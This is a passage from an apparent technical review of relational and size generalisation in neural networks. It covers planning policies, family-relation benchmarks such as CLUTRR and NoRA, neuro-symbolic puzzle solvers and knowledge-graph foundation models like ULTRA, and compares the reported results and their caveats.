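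A network whose number of layers grows in proportion to plan length soon becomes impractical. Fewer layers are enough in some domains, where a simple formula can pick the right action and the order of its subgoals without search. To clear a block, for example, the formula only has to find the block directly on top of it. The network then needs just enough layers to follow the chain of subgoals down to one that it can achieve immediately. If each subgoal splits into several others, this chain is much shorter than the plan, growing only with the logarithm of the plan's length. A tower allows no such reduction, because each block leads only to the next one up.

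Mao and colleagues applied this analysis to six standard domains, for goals that consist of a single fact:

| Domain | Task | Regression width | Is a fixed breadth enough? | Depth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | Rearrange blocks | 1 | Yes | Grows with size |
| Logistics | Deliver packages by truck and plane | 0 | Yes | Grows with size |
| Gripper | Carry balls between rooms | 0 | Yes | Fixed |
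| Rover | Collect samples and images on a planet | 0 | Yes | Grows with size |
| Elevator | Take passengers to their floors | 0 | Yes | Grows with size |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to target squares | None | No | Grows with size |

A network of fixed depth is enough for Gripper because the robot can move directly between any two rooms, so it never has to find a route. In Sokoban, several boxes may block the way to a square, and no simple rule determines the order in which to move them. Mao and colleagues think it likely that no network of fixed size can solve Sokoban in general.

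The analysis shows that a suitable network exists for the other five domains, but it doesn't show that training will find it. When a problem has several goals, achieving them one by one usually doesn't give the shortest plan, though it still gives a valid plan in Logistics, Gripper, Rover and Elevator.

### The same relations with different numbers of layers

To test these predictions, Mao and colleagues trained Neural Logic Machines of breadth 2 on instances with about 10 objects and tested them on instances with up to 50. The networks received the same kind of relational input but differed in depth.

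In the matching task, a policy must select one object each of types A, B and C, such that A matches B and B matches C. Only one such triple exists. Choosing the right A requires two steps of backward reasoning, from A to a matching B and from B to a matching C. In the simplified Logistics task, a truck must navigate a network of mostly one-way roads between cities. In the blocks-world task, the goal is to clear one particular block. The table shows averages over three training runs.

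| Task | Number of layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1 | 20% solved | 2% | 0% |
| Matching | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics | 3, 7 and 11, growing with size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clearing a block | 3 | 100%, in 2.9 steps | 100%, in 10.2 steps | 100%, in 15.7 steps |
| Clearing a block | 4, 6 and 8, growing with size | 100%, in 2.5 steps | 100%, in 3.1 steps | 100%, in 3.5 steps |

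The Logistics result is the most informative of the three. With 10 cities, both networks have three layers and solve every instance, so testing at the training size could not distinguish them. With 50 cities, one still solves every instance, while the other, which still has three layers, fails on three quarters of them. Dong and colleagues' experiments had suggested that a Neural Logic Machine that masters small problems will also solve large ones. The three-layer network is a counterexample, because it had relational input, shared weights and a perfect score on small instances, but too few layers for the longer routes.

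The growing network adds layers by repeating a trained layer, but someone who knows the maps has to decide how many it needs. Mao and colleagues used n/5 + 1 layers for n cities so that the number of layers would exceed the longest distance on the map. On a map of 50 cities with much longer routes, 11 layers could again be too few.

In the blocks-world task, both networks succeed every time, because moving clear blocks to the table at random eventually uncovers any block. Success rates therefore don't distinguish them, but at 50 blocks the three-layer network takes more than four times as many steps as the deeper one.

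The deeper network's average plan grows by only one step between 10 and 50 blocks, which partly reflects how the test problems were made. Mao and colleagues used Dong and colleagues' random generator, so a typical target block has few others on top of it even in a large world. Adding a predicate can remove the need for a deep network. Given Above(x, y), a network can find the top block over A in one step by looking for an x where both Above(x, A) and Clear(x) are true. The coordinates in the 2019 blocks-world input provided much the same shortcut.

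### Domains that need a third variable

Most later work on planning policies uses graph neural networks, which need much less memory than Neural Logic Machines. In *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020) reported graph neural network policies that worked on instances orders of magnitude larger than those in training.

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, asked whether such policies come close to solving every instance of a domain. Their network keeps an internal state for each object. In each of 30 layers, every true fact sends the objects it mentions messages computed by a small network specific to the fact's predicate. They trained on instances small enough for every reachable state to be listed, and compared the policy's plans with the shortest possible ones.

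After training on 4 to 7 blocks, the policy solved all the test instances, which had up to 20 blocks. Where an exact planner could find the shortest plans, the policy's plans were less than 1% longer in total. In the elevator domain, the policy trained on at most 8 floors and 5 passengers and solved 97% of instances with up to 59 floors and 29 passengers.

In Logistics, the policy solved 77% of the instances. On the 15 solved instances with a known shortest plan, it took about 1,600 actions per instance, while the shortest plans averaged about 20 (23,839 actions in total, compared with 308). The program running the policy did not let it return to a state it had already visited, and stopped it only after 10,000 steps. Under these conditions, a poor policy can reach the goal by wandering through new states. When the program instead sampled actions from the policy's probabilities and allowed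 it to revisit states, the policy solved only 14% of the instances.

The cause is the two-variable limit on networks of breadth 2, which also applies to a graph neural network that keeps a state for each object but none for pairs. Suppose a Logistics problem has two cities, each containing one package and the destination of one package. In one version, each package has to be delivered within its own city, and in another, each has to go to the other city. If both cities have identical trucks and planes, every object in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same surroundings, so the network computes the same values for both versions, even though only the second requires a flight. To distinguish them, the network would have to compute which city each package needs to reach, which requires relating a package, a location and a city at once.

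This is consistent with Mao and colleagues' table, in which Logistics needs only a small fixed breadth. The table covers goals with a single fact. If only one package needs delivering, there is only one destination, so the network does not have to match packages with destinations.

A network that keeps a state for every triple of objects could make the distinction, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of objects. In *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024) use a compromise that needs less computation. Their network keeps a state for every pair and combines the pairs (x, y) and (y, z) only if the objects in each pair occur together in some fact. This clearly increased the number of instances solved and improved the quality of the plans.

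They also point out that the choice of predicates can determine whether a policy is learnable. For example, when an agent has to reach a given cell in a grid with obstacles, an ordinary graph neural network can learn a general policy if the cells are objects, with predicates such as At(c) and Adjacent(c, d), but not if the grid is described by coordinates, with At(x, y) and separate adjacency relations for rows and columns. Both descriptions are relational and lifted, and they contain the same information.

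However, a policy can produce long plans even when it isn't missing a rule. Finding the shortest plan in the blocks world is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large instances. A policy that works at every size will therefore probably have to make some unnecessary moves. According to *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), methods that train a network to predict the length of the shortest plan generalise less well in such domains.

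### The 2023 planning competition

The strongest evidence on size comes from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It has ten domains with 90 test instances each, and the largest test instances contain many more objects than the training instances. In the blocks world, the example solutions supplied with the benchmark take up to 102 actions in training and up to 1,786 in the test. Plans in this benchmark therefore get much longer as the number of objects grows, unlike plans for clearing one block.

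*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* by Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026) reports the best result among the studies covered here. Their policy solved 668 of the 900 instances, while LAMA, a widely used classical planner that searches each instance from scratch, solved 586. The table shows how many instances each method solved in each domain, and includes a learned policy that chooses single actions without looking ahead.

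| Domain | Most objects in training | Most objects in test | Policy with lookahead | Policy without lookahead | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 20 | 488 | 90 | 76 | 57 |
| Elevator | 21 | 681 | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| Spanner | 22 | 833 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Satellite | 32 | 402 | 88 | 51 | 90 |
| Transport | 34 | 354 | 86 | 74 | 72 |
| Ferry | 25 | 1,461 | 80 | 62 | 74 |
| Rovers | 28 | 596 | 67 | 27 | 78 |
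| Childsnack | 41 | 1,327 | 64 | 41 | 36 |
| Sokoban | 128 | 9,884 | 13 | 14 | 44 |
| Floortile | 40 | 1,022 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | | | 668 | 519 | 586 |

Before each decision, the best policy runs a limited search from the current state, discarding any state that contains nothing new. The test for newness is deliberately coarse. For a fact such as On(A, B), it checks only whether A has been on some block before and whether some block has been on B. The network then scores all the states reached. The policy jumps to the best one, which may be several actions away, and never backtracks.

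The success at larger sizes is therefore partly due to a hand-designed search that works the same way at any size. The search also reduces what the network has to represent. Satellite and Rovers, which both need more than two variables, are two of the domains in which the lookahead policy gained most.

The gap between 668 and 519 probably overstates the benefit of looking ahead, though. Each policy could make at most 1,000 choices per instance, but one choice can cover several actions with lookahead and only one without it. The benchmark's longest example plan for Ferry has 3,895 actions. The policy without lookahead also had only 15 minutes per instance, while the lookahead policy had 60.

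*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) reports that a closely related single-action policy solved every Ferry instance, averaging 736 actions. The failures in the other study may therefore have come from the limits rather than from a wrong rule.

The comparison with LAMA also needs care because LAMA needs no training and works on any domain, whereas each learned policy was trained for up to 12 hours per run on instances of its own domain. Aichmüller and colleagues also tested five saved versions of each policy and reported the best result, so the test instances influenced which version was reported. LAMA's score also varies with the set-up. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), which tests policies that language models write as programs, reports that LAMA solved 557 of the 900 instances, rather than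 586. A difference of a few instances between a learned method and LAMA therefore means little, but a lead of 82 is larger than this variation.

The remaining failures have different causes. Sokoban is the domain without a fixed breadth in Mao and colleagues' table, and the lookahead policy solved none of its medium or hard instances. Floortile, in which a robot paints tiles and can trap itself behind wet paint, gave the policy too little to learn from, because failed attempts rarely contained a useful example. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches and serving them to children, the largest instances have about 47 million possible actions at the start. Just listing them takes up to ten minutes, so a policy might run out of time even if it had learned the right rule.

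Lifted descriptions also help with learning from failed attempts. Hindsight relabelling is a training method that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another goal that it did reach. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) compares two ways of doing this in a maze. Relabelling did not help when the new goal had to be part of the original one, because the original goal was a single location. Ten runs totalling 120 hours produced no successful attempts. When the method could instead replace the target with the location the agent had reached, the policy learned to solve every test maze.

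Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner instead used ordinary search to find solutions during training. Their network estimates how many actions remain until the goal. A policy that takes the action with the best estimate solved all 90 blocks-world instances, with up to 488 blocks, after training on fewer than 30. A search guided by the same estimates solved 79% of them. In Spanner, the policy solved 100% of instances and the search solved 27%.

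They attribute this partly to the huge number of possible actions and partly to the estimates themselves. The simple policy only has to rank the actions available in one state, while the search has to compare estimates from different states. As instances grew larger, the ranking within a state stayed useful for longer than the estimates themselves. Search did help in the two puzzle domains, raising the share of instances solved from 14% to 32% in Sokoban and from 20% to 28% in Floortile.

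In this study's blocks world tests, the learned policy took 444 actions on average and LAMA took 303, but each average covers only the instances that the method solved. LAMA solved 61% of the instances, and its failures were probably mostly on large ones that need long plans. The averages therefore don't show which method finds shorter plans. Finding out would require comparing plan lengths on instances that both methods solved.

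Each of these policies works in only one domain. *GADAR* (2026) trains a single model on seven domains, and this model can also choose actions in unseen domains without search. On the seven training domains, it matches single-domain models on average. A new domain has new predicates and action schemas, so generalising to it is a different test from handling more objects.

### How generators shape the test

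PDDL, the official language for planning domains, cannot specify which starting situations and goals count as instances of a domain. A separate program, called a generator, defines them, and researchers usually write it by hand. In *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write generators for chosen types of instance and checked the results automatically.

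The competition's blocks-world generator favours a small number of towers, so with hundreds of blocks, some towers have to be tall. The competition is therefore a more demanding test of depth than the worlds with many short towers in the 2019 experiments, but a perfect score is weaker evidence of performance on worlds with many towers.

In Satellite, where satellites have to point at targets and take images, Müller and colleagues compared a graph neural network policy with a policy that a language model had written as a program. Both solved between 80% and 100% of ordinary instances with 10 to 100 objects. When every satellite started with an instrument already switched on, the neural policy still solved nearly all the instances, but the program solved far fewer because of a bug that could make it fail in this situation. Increasing the number of objects had not exposed the bug.

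An experiment with Transport, a delivery domain, shows that a larger instance may still require little planning. Müller and colleagues generated instances with a single package, a vehicle already beside it, and a destination one or two roads away. Three or four actions solve such an instance, however many other vehicles and locations it contains. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to write plans. On ordinary Transport instances, its success rate quickly fell to nearly zero as the number of objects grew. On the instances with one nearby package, it stayed above 75% up to 100 objects.

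## Benchmarks with longer relation chains, new relations and new arities

A planning policy that generalises from 20 blocks to 488 handles many more objects, but its predicates and actions stay the same. Other benchmarks use fairly small problems and change their structure instead. They may test a network on longer chains of inference, new combinations of rules, or a relation it has never received as input.

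### Family relations up to ten steps apart

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, test longer chains and new combinations with short stories about invented families. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and telephones his brother Boyd, who takes his son Jim to a baseball game. The question is how Brett and Jim are related. Three facts link them, and a model has to combine these into "grandfather". Every rule in the benchmark has the same form as the grandparent rule:

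r(x, z) ← ∃y (r₁(x, y) ∧ r₂(y, z))

Each application of such a rule shortens the chain by one fact, so a chain of ten facts takes nine applications. That chain involves only 11 people, so the problems get much deeper without getting much larger.

Sinha and colleagues trained models on chains of either two to three facts or two to four, with 5,000 stories for each length, and tested them on chains of up to ten. They also excluded a tenth of the combinations longer than two facts from training, so the benchmark includes new combinations at familiar lengths.

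Most of the models read the stories as text, but a graph attention network (a type of graph neural network) received the facts as a graph. It was nearly perfect on held-out combinations of three facts, well ahead of the text models, although every model got worse as the chains grew.

The graph network's lead does not show that it learned the family rules better, because the text models were about as good when Sinha and colleagues used the same phrasings in training and testing. Relational input helped here mainly because the network did not have to parse unfamiliar sentences.

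Relational input also didn't make the network robust to extra facts. After training on stories with no irrelevant facts, it answered every question about similar stories correctly. Its accuracy fell to 24% when the stories contained extra facts that formed a second route between people on the chain, even though these facts didn't change the correct answers. Training on such stories raised it to 98%.

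### Choosing which relations to combine first

Later models did much better on long chains by building in the composition of relations. Neural theorem provers work backwards from a question, using learned rules to replace it with simpler questions, and match relations by the similarity of their learned vectors. They have to consider every possible proof, which takes too long on large problems. In *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, Minervini, Riedel and colleagues (2020) trained the prover to select promising rules instead.

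*Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (2021) presents the Edge Transformer, which keeps a vector for every pair of objects. It updates the vector for (x, z) using the vectors for (x, y) and (y, z), for every y. A Neural Logic Machine of breadth 3 combines the same pairs when it computes the grandparent rule.

*Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) introduces the EpiGNN and compares it with these models. The table shows accuracy after training on chains of two to four facts, and some of the figures come from earlier papers. R5 and NCRL are rule learners that select one path between two people and repeatedly replace neighbouring relations on it with a single relation. R-GCN and NBFNet are general-purpose graph neural networks, and the LSTM is a recurrent network that reads its input as a sequence.

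| Model | 5 facts | 8 facts | 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiGNN | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| R5 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| NCRL | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| Minervini and colleagues' prover, best version | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| Edge Transformer | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| LSTM | 98% | 84% | 78% |
| Graph attention network | 99% | 71% | 68% |
| NBFNet | 83% | 53% | 53% |
| R-GCN | 97% | 52% | 45% |

Most of these models have similar accuracy on chains of five facts, but at ten facts their accuracy ranges from 45% to 98%. The order in which they combine relations is part of the reason. Khalid and Schockaert give the example of a person's father's father's brother's daughter's brother's mother. A network that works from left to right has to represent the great-uncle's daughter along the way, a relation that may never have occurred in training. If it first infers that the last person is the father's aunt, it needs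 only familiar relations to reach "great-aunt".

The EpiGNN stores, for each person, a probability distribution over possible relations to the person at the start of the chain. These are abstract relations that the network learns for itself. If f gives the probabilities for one person and r those for the next link, the distribution for the next person is

Σ f(i) · r(j) · a(i, j), summed over all i and j

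where a(i, j) is a learned distribution for the result of combining relations i and j. For example, if y is x's parent with probability 0.8 and z is certainly y's parent, "grandparent" receives 0.8 from this combination. The network also runs the calculation backwards from the other end of the chain and combines the two results at people in between.

Removing the requirement that these vectors be probability distributions cut average accuracy from 99% to 36%. A version that worked only from left to right scored 82% on the longest chains. Every version took relational input, so relational input alone does not explain the EpiGNN's success, just as it did not explain why maxima outperformed sums in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

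The usual Neural Logic Machine has a further problem with longer chains, because each layer has its own weights. At breadth 3, a chain of four facts needs four layers and a chain of ten needs eight, so training on short chains does not push the last four layers towards the right weights.

Success on ten-fact chains doesn't carry over to every test of relational reasoning. On five hard artificial worlds from the Graphlog benchmark, where test graphs are about as large as training graphs but require new applications of the rules, the best score in each world ranged from 69% to 91%. NBFNet was right on only about half of the ten-fact family chains, but in standard tests of predicting missing facts in new graphs, it placed the right entity in the top ten of 51 candidates 83% to 96% of the time. The graphs in those tests contain new entities but don't require longer inference than the training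 graphs.

Khalid and Schockaert also introduced problems that cannot be solved from a single path. The problems use spatial relations between regions, such as "overlaps" and "lies inside". Each path leaves several possible relations, and the answer is the one that all paths allow. After training on problems with up to three paths of two to four facts each, the EpiGNN got 80% right on problems with three paths of nine facts each. R5 and Minervini and colleagues' prover scored zero on paths of five or more facts because they took over 30 minutes, so the zeros reflect running time rather than wrong answers. Both systems' designs are also unsuited to rules that leave several possibilities open.

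### Facts that lie off the path

Das, Peñaloza and colleagues argue in *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025) that these benchmarks share a simplification. To solve CLUTRR, a model only has to find a path between two people and compose the relations along it, and several successful models have this procedure built in. Even the spatial problems mostly require composing paths and comparing the results. A high score may therefore show that the architecture suits the benchmark, but little about relational reasoning in general.

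Their own benchmark, NoRA, differs in that inferring a relation between two entities can require facts that are not on the path between them. In one example, John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. Under the rules, anyone with a schoolmate is underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome runs through John and does not include Eve, but without the fact about Eve, John could be an adult who has moved away.

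NoRA also includes ambiguous facts. Suppose Bob lives in either Paris or Rome, and his colleague Mary lives in Rome. Colleagues live in the same place and nobody lives in two places, so Bob must live in Rome. A model has to check both possibilities and discard the one that breaks a rule. Several relations can also hold between the same two people, such as "aunt" and "maternal aunt", and the model has to list them all.

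Das and colleagues generated stories with 20 to 50 people and places from 284 rules, which the models had to learn from examples. They measured difficulty in four ways and included a test beyond the training range for each:

- Depth is the number of inference steps. Training problems need at most 6.
- Width is the number of different derivations that the ambiguities require. Training problems need at most 5.
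- Backtrack load is the number of inference steps divided by the number of people and places involved. It is high when a derivation uses the same links more than once, and training problems have at most 1.5.
- The off-path count is the number of facts in the derivation that lie on no path between the two people or places in question. Training problems have at most 2, and the harder test problems have at least 3.

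The table gives results for stories without ambiguity. An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly the right set of relations. The relation-aware Transformer is a forerunner of the Edge Transformer.

| Model | Same difficulty as training | Greater depth | Greater backtrack load | More off-path facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer, one input relation per pair | 80.0% | 82.2% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
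| Edge Transformer, several per pair | 80.0% | 49.4% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Relation-aware Transformer, several per pair | 82.7% | 76.8% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| NBFNet | 67.9% | 76.4% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| R-GCN | 57.9% | 74.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| EpiGNN | 53.9% | 71.6% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

The EpiGNN, which solved 98% of the longest family chains, got only 54% right on problems no harder than those in training. Das and colleagues left out R5 and NCRL, which can follow only a single path. They also left out Minervini and colleagues' prover, which is too slow and cannot represent the constraints.

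They also did not test a Neural Logic Machine. Its design doesn't rule out this kind of reasoning, because the Reduce operation can turn "John has some schoolmate" into a property of John. That doesn't show that the model would learn the rules in training.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates the collapse, because a model that answers "aunt" but misses "maternal aunt" gets no credit. On weighted F1, which gives partial credit, the better Edge Transformer scored 0.41 on the problems with more off-path facts.

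The high scores at greater depth overstate how well models handle depth, because randomly generated deep problems tend to be easy in other respects, such as having few off-path facts. When Das and colleagues held width and backtrack load fixed, the accuracy of the Edge Transformer with several relations per pair fell from over 80% at depth four to between 20% and 60% at depth six.

A flaw in the test also made ambiguity look easier to handle. Most of the ambiguous problems had a shortcut that let a model ignore the ambiguity. The Edge Transformer got 81% of those right, but only 51% of the 390 problems that required it to rule out a possibility.

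A second version of NoRA gives stronger evidence that the models fail to combine what they have learned. Das and colleagues built each of its test problems by joining parts of training problems, so a model that had learned the parts and could combine them could solve every test problem. The models again did badly on off-path reasoning.

However, the ranking of these architectures depends on the rules, so one benchmark is not enough to establish it. In a simpler world of drugs, genes and diseases with 55 rules, an EpiGNN that takes minima solved 77% of the problems with more off-path facts, compared with about 49% for the Edge Transformers. On problems with greater depth, the EpiGNN solved 35% and the Edge Transformers solved 85% to 91%.

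Das and colleagues also tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer models have since surpassed. They gave it the complete list of rules, so it only had to apply them. It solved nearly all problems with no off-path facts but none that combined three off-path facts with a depth of seven. Some of its successes at greater depth relied on knowledge outside the list, such as the rule that a sibling's sibling is a sibling, which takes at least four steps to derive from the listed rules.

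*Project Auto-World* (2026) automates the search for harder problems, using NoRA's rules and a second set written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. It also points out that difficulty depends on the model being tested, so the problems a generator finds may be hard for one model but easy for another.

### Recognising symbols and reasoning with them

In all these graph experiments, the models receive correct symbols. Some researchers expect that a network that learns to recognise symbols in images can then combine them in new ways. *Grounding vs. Compositionality* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026) tests this idea on pictures of number puzzles.

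Shahid and Rothe built on Logic Tensor Networks, in which small networks give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1, and fuzzy versions of "and" and "for all" measure how well the statements satisfy a set of rules. Their version, iLTN, keeps a probability for every digit in every cell. In each round, it adjusts these probabilities to satisfy the rules better, moves towards a definite choice of digits, and determines whether to stop. Training compares its answer with the solution after every round. The baseline, which they call "grounding-only", predicts the solution from the image in one step.

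They tested each system on 50 puzzles for each of three kinds of novelty:

| Change between training and test | Baseline | iLTN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 as clues in training, 5–9 in the test | 8% | 62% |
| Sudoku rules in training, added arithmetic rules in the test | 22% | 52% |
| Easier puzzles in training, puzzles needing longer deductions in the test | 4% | 36% |

Both systems recognised about 95% of the training digits, so recognising digits well was not enough for the baseline to solve these puzzles. Shahid and Rothe describe their findings as "conclusive evidence" that recognising symbols is necessary but insufficient for generalisation, and that reasoning needs its own training objective.

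The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the two systems differ in more than their training objective. iLTN has many rounds in which to work on a puzzle, while the baseline has one, and this could account for much of the gap. The baseline was also trained on complete solutions, so its training was not limited to recognising symbols. All the puzzles are artificial, and Shahid and Rothe do not mention repeating the training from different random starting points. The differences are too large to be explained by the choice of 50 puzzles, but 36% on the hardest task is far from reliable reasoning.

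The first two tests also need careful interpretation. Neither system could name the unseen digits, so "solving" a puzzle with them evidently meant keeping them distinct as the rules require. In the second test, a person added the arithmetic rules to the set that iLTN tries to satisfy. It is useful that iLTN could apply new rules given to it explicitly, but it did not have to work out what an unfamiliar relation means.

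A third version of the system received correct symbols in place of images. On average, it solved about eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the full system, which learned from images. Shahid and Rothe suggest that noisy images forced the full system to learn more robust reasoning. The result suggests that clean symbolic input does not always help, but it doesn't show that learning to recognise symbols is necessary, because the third version already had the symbols.

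### Comparing objects by fixed wiring

In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) build a comparison of objects directly into a network. Their system, SLOT-DWN, separates an image into objects and describes each one with 320 bits. For every pair of objects, it passes the first bit of both to one lookup table, the second bit of both to another, and so on. Each table has four entries, one for each combination of two bits, and can learn a function such as "the bits are equal". The system uses the same tables for every pair. Further layers of lookup tables then combine the results.

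An unfamiliar object has an unfamiliar pattern of bits, but each table still receives one of the same four combinations, so the network can recognise that two new objects are the same. After training on only five of 100 objects, it was 98.6% accurate at judging whether two of the other 95 were the same, compared with 88.0% for OCRA, the strongest earlier system. On three more complex tasks, the two systems were within about three percentage points of each other.

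Eren and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. In the first task below, the system is given a pair of objects that are either the same or different, and has to find another pair with that relation. In the second, it has to find the object missing from a set of three.

| Version | Matching relations | Missing object |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.5% | 84.4% |
| No comparison layer | 73.3% | 75.1% |
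| Comparison layer with learned wiring | 65.9% | 67.1% |
| Comparison layer with random wiring | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| Objects in no fixed order | 61.8% | 56.3% |
| Image not separated into objects | 57.4% | 60.8% |

Eren and colleagues consider the fixed wiring a key reason the system generalises. The ablation supports this, because a comparison layer with the wrong wiring performed worse than no comparison layer. But removing the fixed order or the separation into objects reduced performance about as much, so the wiring works only together with these other parts.

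Unlike a Neural Logic Machine, the system needs objects in a fixed order. It applies the same comparison layer to every pair, but its later layers have separate inputs for each position in the image. After training, it can therefore handle new objects but not a different number of them. It also did worse than larger systems on puzzles that combined several relations. With three relations and unfamiliar shapes, it solved 70.4% of puzzles, compared with 78.3% for the best system.

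### What a new predicate would need

A Neural Logic Machine has the opposite limitation. It accepts any number of objects, but only the predicates for which it has weights.

Suppose a network of breadth 3 receives the four relations Father, Mother, Son and Daughter and computes eight predicates of each arity in its first layer. Adding Married(x, y) to the input would require 80 new weights in that layer: 16 for properties, 16 for relations between pairs and 48 for relations among triples. Training has not set these weights. Married would have no effect if they were zero, and random values would disrupt what the network has learned, so it must be trained again with examples that include marriages.

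A person can sometimes avoid this by reusing an existing input. A network that has learned Grandparent from Parent will find everyone's boss's boss if the Parent table is filled with "x supervises y" facts instead. But the person has to recognise that the two relations play the same role, and this does not help with a relation that works differently.

A higher arity causes a similar problem. Raising a network's breadth from 2 to 3 makes room for the three-place relation Introduced(x, y, z), but it adds weights that need training. A network trained only on properties and two-place relations has no weights for a three-place input predicate, even if it already uses triples internally.

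Splitting the relation into pairs loses information. Suppose Ann introduced Bill to Eve, Ann introduced Fay to Claire, and Dan introduced Bill to Claire. Three two-place relations could record who introduced whom, who was introduced to whom, and who made an introduction to whom. They would contain Ann–Bill, Bill–Claire and Ann–Claire, the same entries that would result if Ann had introduced Bill to Claire, which she never did. *HyperRAG* (2026) argues that any straightforward way of splitting a relation into pairs loses the original facts, the role each participant played, or the number of times they took part together.

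Treating each introduction as an extra object solves this particular problem, because separate two-place relations can then link the introduction to the person who made it and to the two people who met. But these relations are new predicates for a Neural Logic Machine and need their own weights.

### Treating relations as objects

ULTRA, a model from *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023), has no weights specific to any one relation, much as a Neural Logic Machine has none specific to any one object. It works on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

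ULTRA first builds another graph, in which each relation is a node. *LLM as Prompter* (2024) explains that two relations can be connected in four ways, depending on whether the entity they share is the head or tail of each. For example, "born in" and "located in" have a tail-to-head connection because Warsaw is the tail of a "born in" fact and the head of (Warsaw, located in, Poland). In a graph about books, "written by" and "citizen of" are connected in the same way through the author.

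A graph neural network runs on this second graph and computes a vector for each relation from its connections. *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) describes such models as starting by marking the relation in the question with ones and all others with zeros. Another graph neural network then uses the vectors to find the missing entity in the original graph. The only weights that depend on the type of connection are those for the four types, which are the same in every knowledge graph, so a new relation gets a vector without any training.

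One drawback is that ULTRA gives two relations the same vector, whatever they mean, if they have exactly the same connections to everything else, including the relation in the question. A Neural Logic Machine treats identical blocks similarly.

*Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) describes training ULTRA on three knowledge graphs and evaluating it on 57. In the zero-shot tests, ULTRA received no further training on the new graph. The table shows how often it placed the right entity in its top ten on four of the graphs, compared with the best earlier model trained specifically on each one.

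| Graph | ULTRA, all entities as candidates | ULTRA, 50 wrong candidates | Best specifically trained model, 50 wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM 1k | 9.2% | 79.6% | 62.5% |
| HM 3k | 7.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| HM 5k | 7.1% | 69.4% | 39.9% |
| IndigoBM | 64.8% | 99.5% | 78.8% |

These results are good evidence that what a network learns about relations can carry over to another graph, but the score depends heavily on the number of candidates. With 50 wrong candidates, random guessing would put the right one in the top ten about 20% of the time. When ULTRA had to rank every entity, it succeeded less than 10% of the time on three of the four graphs.

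Das and colleagues note that missing facts often don't follow logically from the known ones, so a model has to predict them from statistical regularities. ULTRA's scores therefore show that it transfers useful patterns to new relations, but they are weaker evidence that it learned rules that hold without exception.

*Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) compares ULTRA with three later models of this kind. Of these, TRIX and Flock have the highest reported zero-shot scores on two standard groups of tests. The paper also describes models that handle new relations by using a language model to interpret a relation's name, and others that learn from examples supplied with the question. Its own method changes how the graph represents facts so that ordinary graph neural networks can work with unseen relations.

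### Arities absent from training

ULTRA's four types of connection are defined for facts with one head and one tail. A relation with three participants has three positions, so two such relations can share an entity in nine ways. If each combination of positions had its own weights, a model trained only on two-participant facts would again have no trained weights for the third position.

*HYPER* (2025) extends this family of models to knowledge hypergraphs, in which a single fact can link any number of entities. Its input encodes each entity's position within a fact, so the model can represent relations of different arities in the same form. This removes the fixed limit on arity, but the model may not answer correctly on a new arity, just as it may not on a new number of objects.

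None of the zero-shot scores in the table tests an arity absent from training, because every fact in those graphs is a triple with two entities. A suitable test would train a model on relations among two or three entities, then test it on relations among four. It would also need new relations among two or three entities, to separate the effect of a new arity from that of a new relation. A high average score on hypergraphs of mixed arity would not show generalisation to new arities if every arity in the test had also occurred in training.

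Language models can receive a relation of any arity as a sentence, but they still have difficulty relating many things at once. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tests them on visual-pattern puzzles, biology and chemistry. On the pattern puzzles, they applied the simplest rules almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell sharply when a rule required combining more elements at once. Across the benchmark, the number of elements that had to be combined at once predicted failure more reliably than input size or the number of entities. The tasks are mostly synthetic and multiple-choice, so they may not show exactly where the reasoning goes wrong.

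## Networks that read raw grids or sequences

Some networks that receive no relations as input also solve problems much larger than those they trained on. For example, one trained on pictures of 9×9 mazes solves nearly all 59×59 mazes. Size generalisation therefore does not require predicates in the input. But these networks have relations built into their wiring or into the way they number positions, so they do not show that a network can generalise this way without relational structure.

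### Which networks accept another size

A network can run on a problem of a new size only if none of its weights are tied to specific positions or symbols that change with the size.

| Network | Can it run on a larger problem? |
|---|---|
| Fully connected network | No, because every input position has its own weights |
| Convolutional network without fully connected layers | Yes, because the same small filters slide over the whole input |
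| Transformer | Yes, but the new positions may have encodings that training never used |
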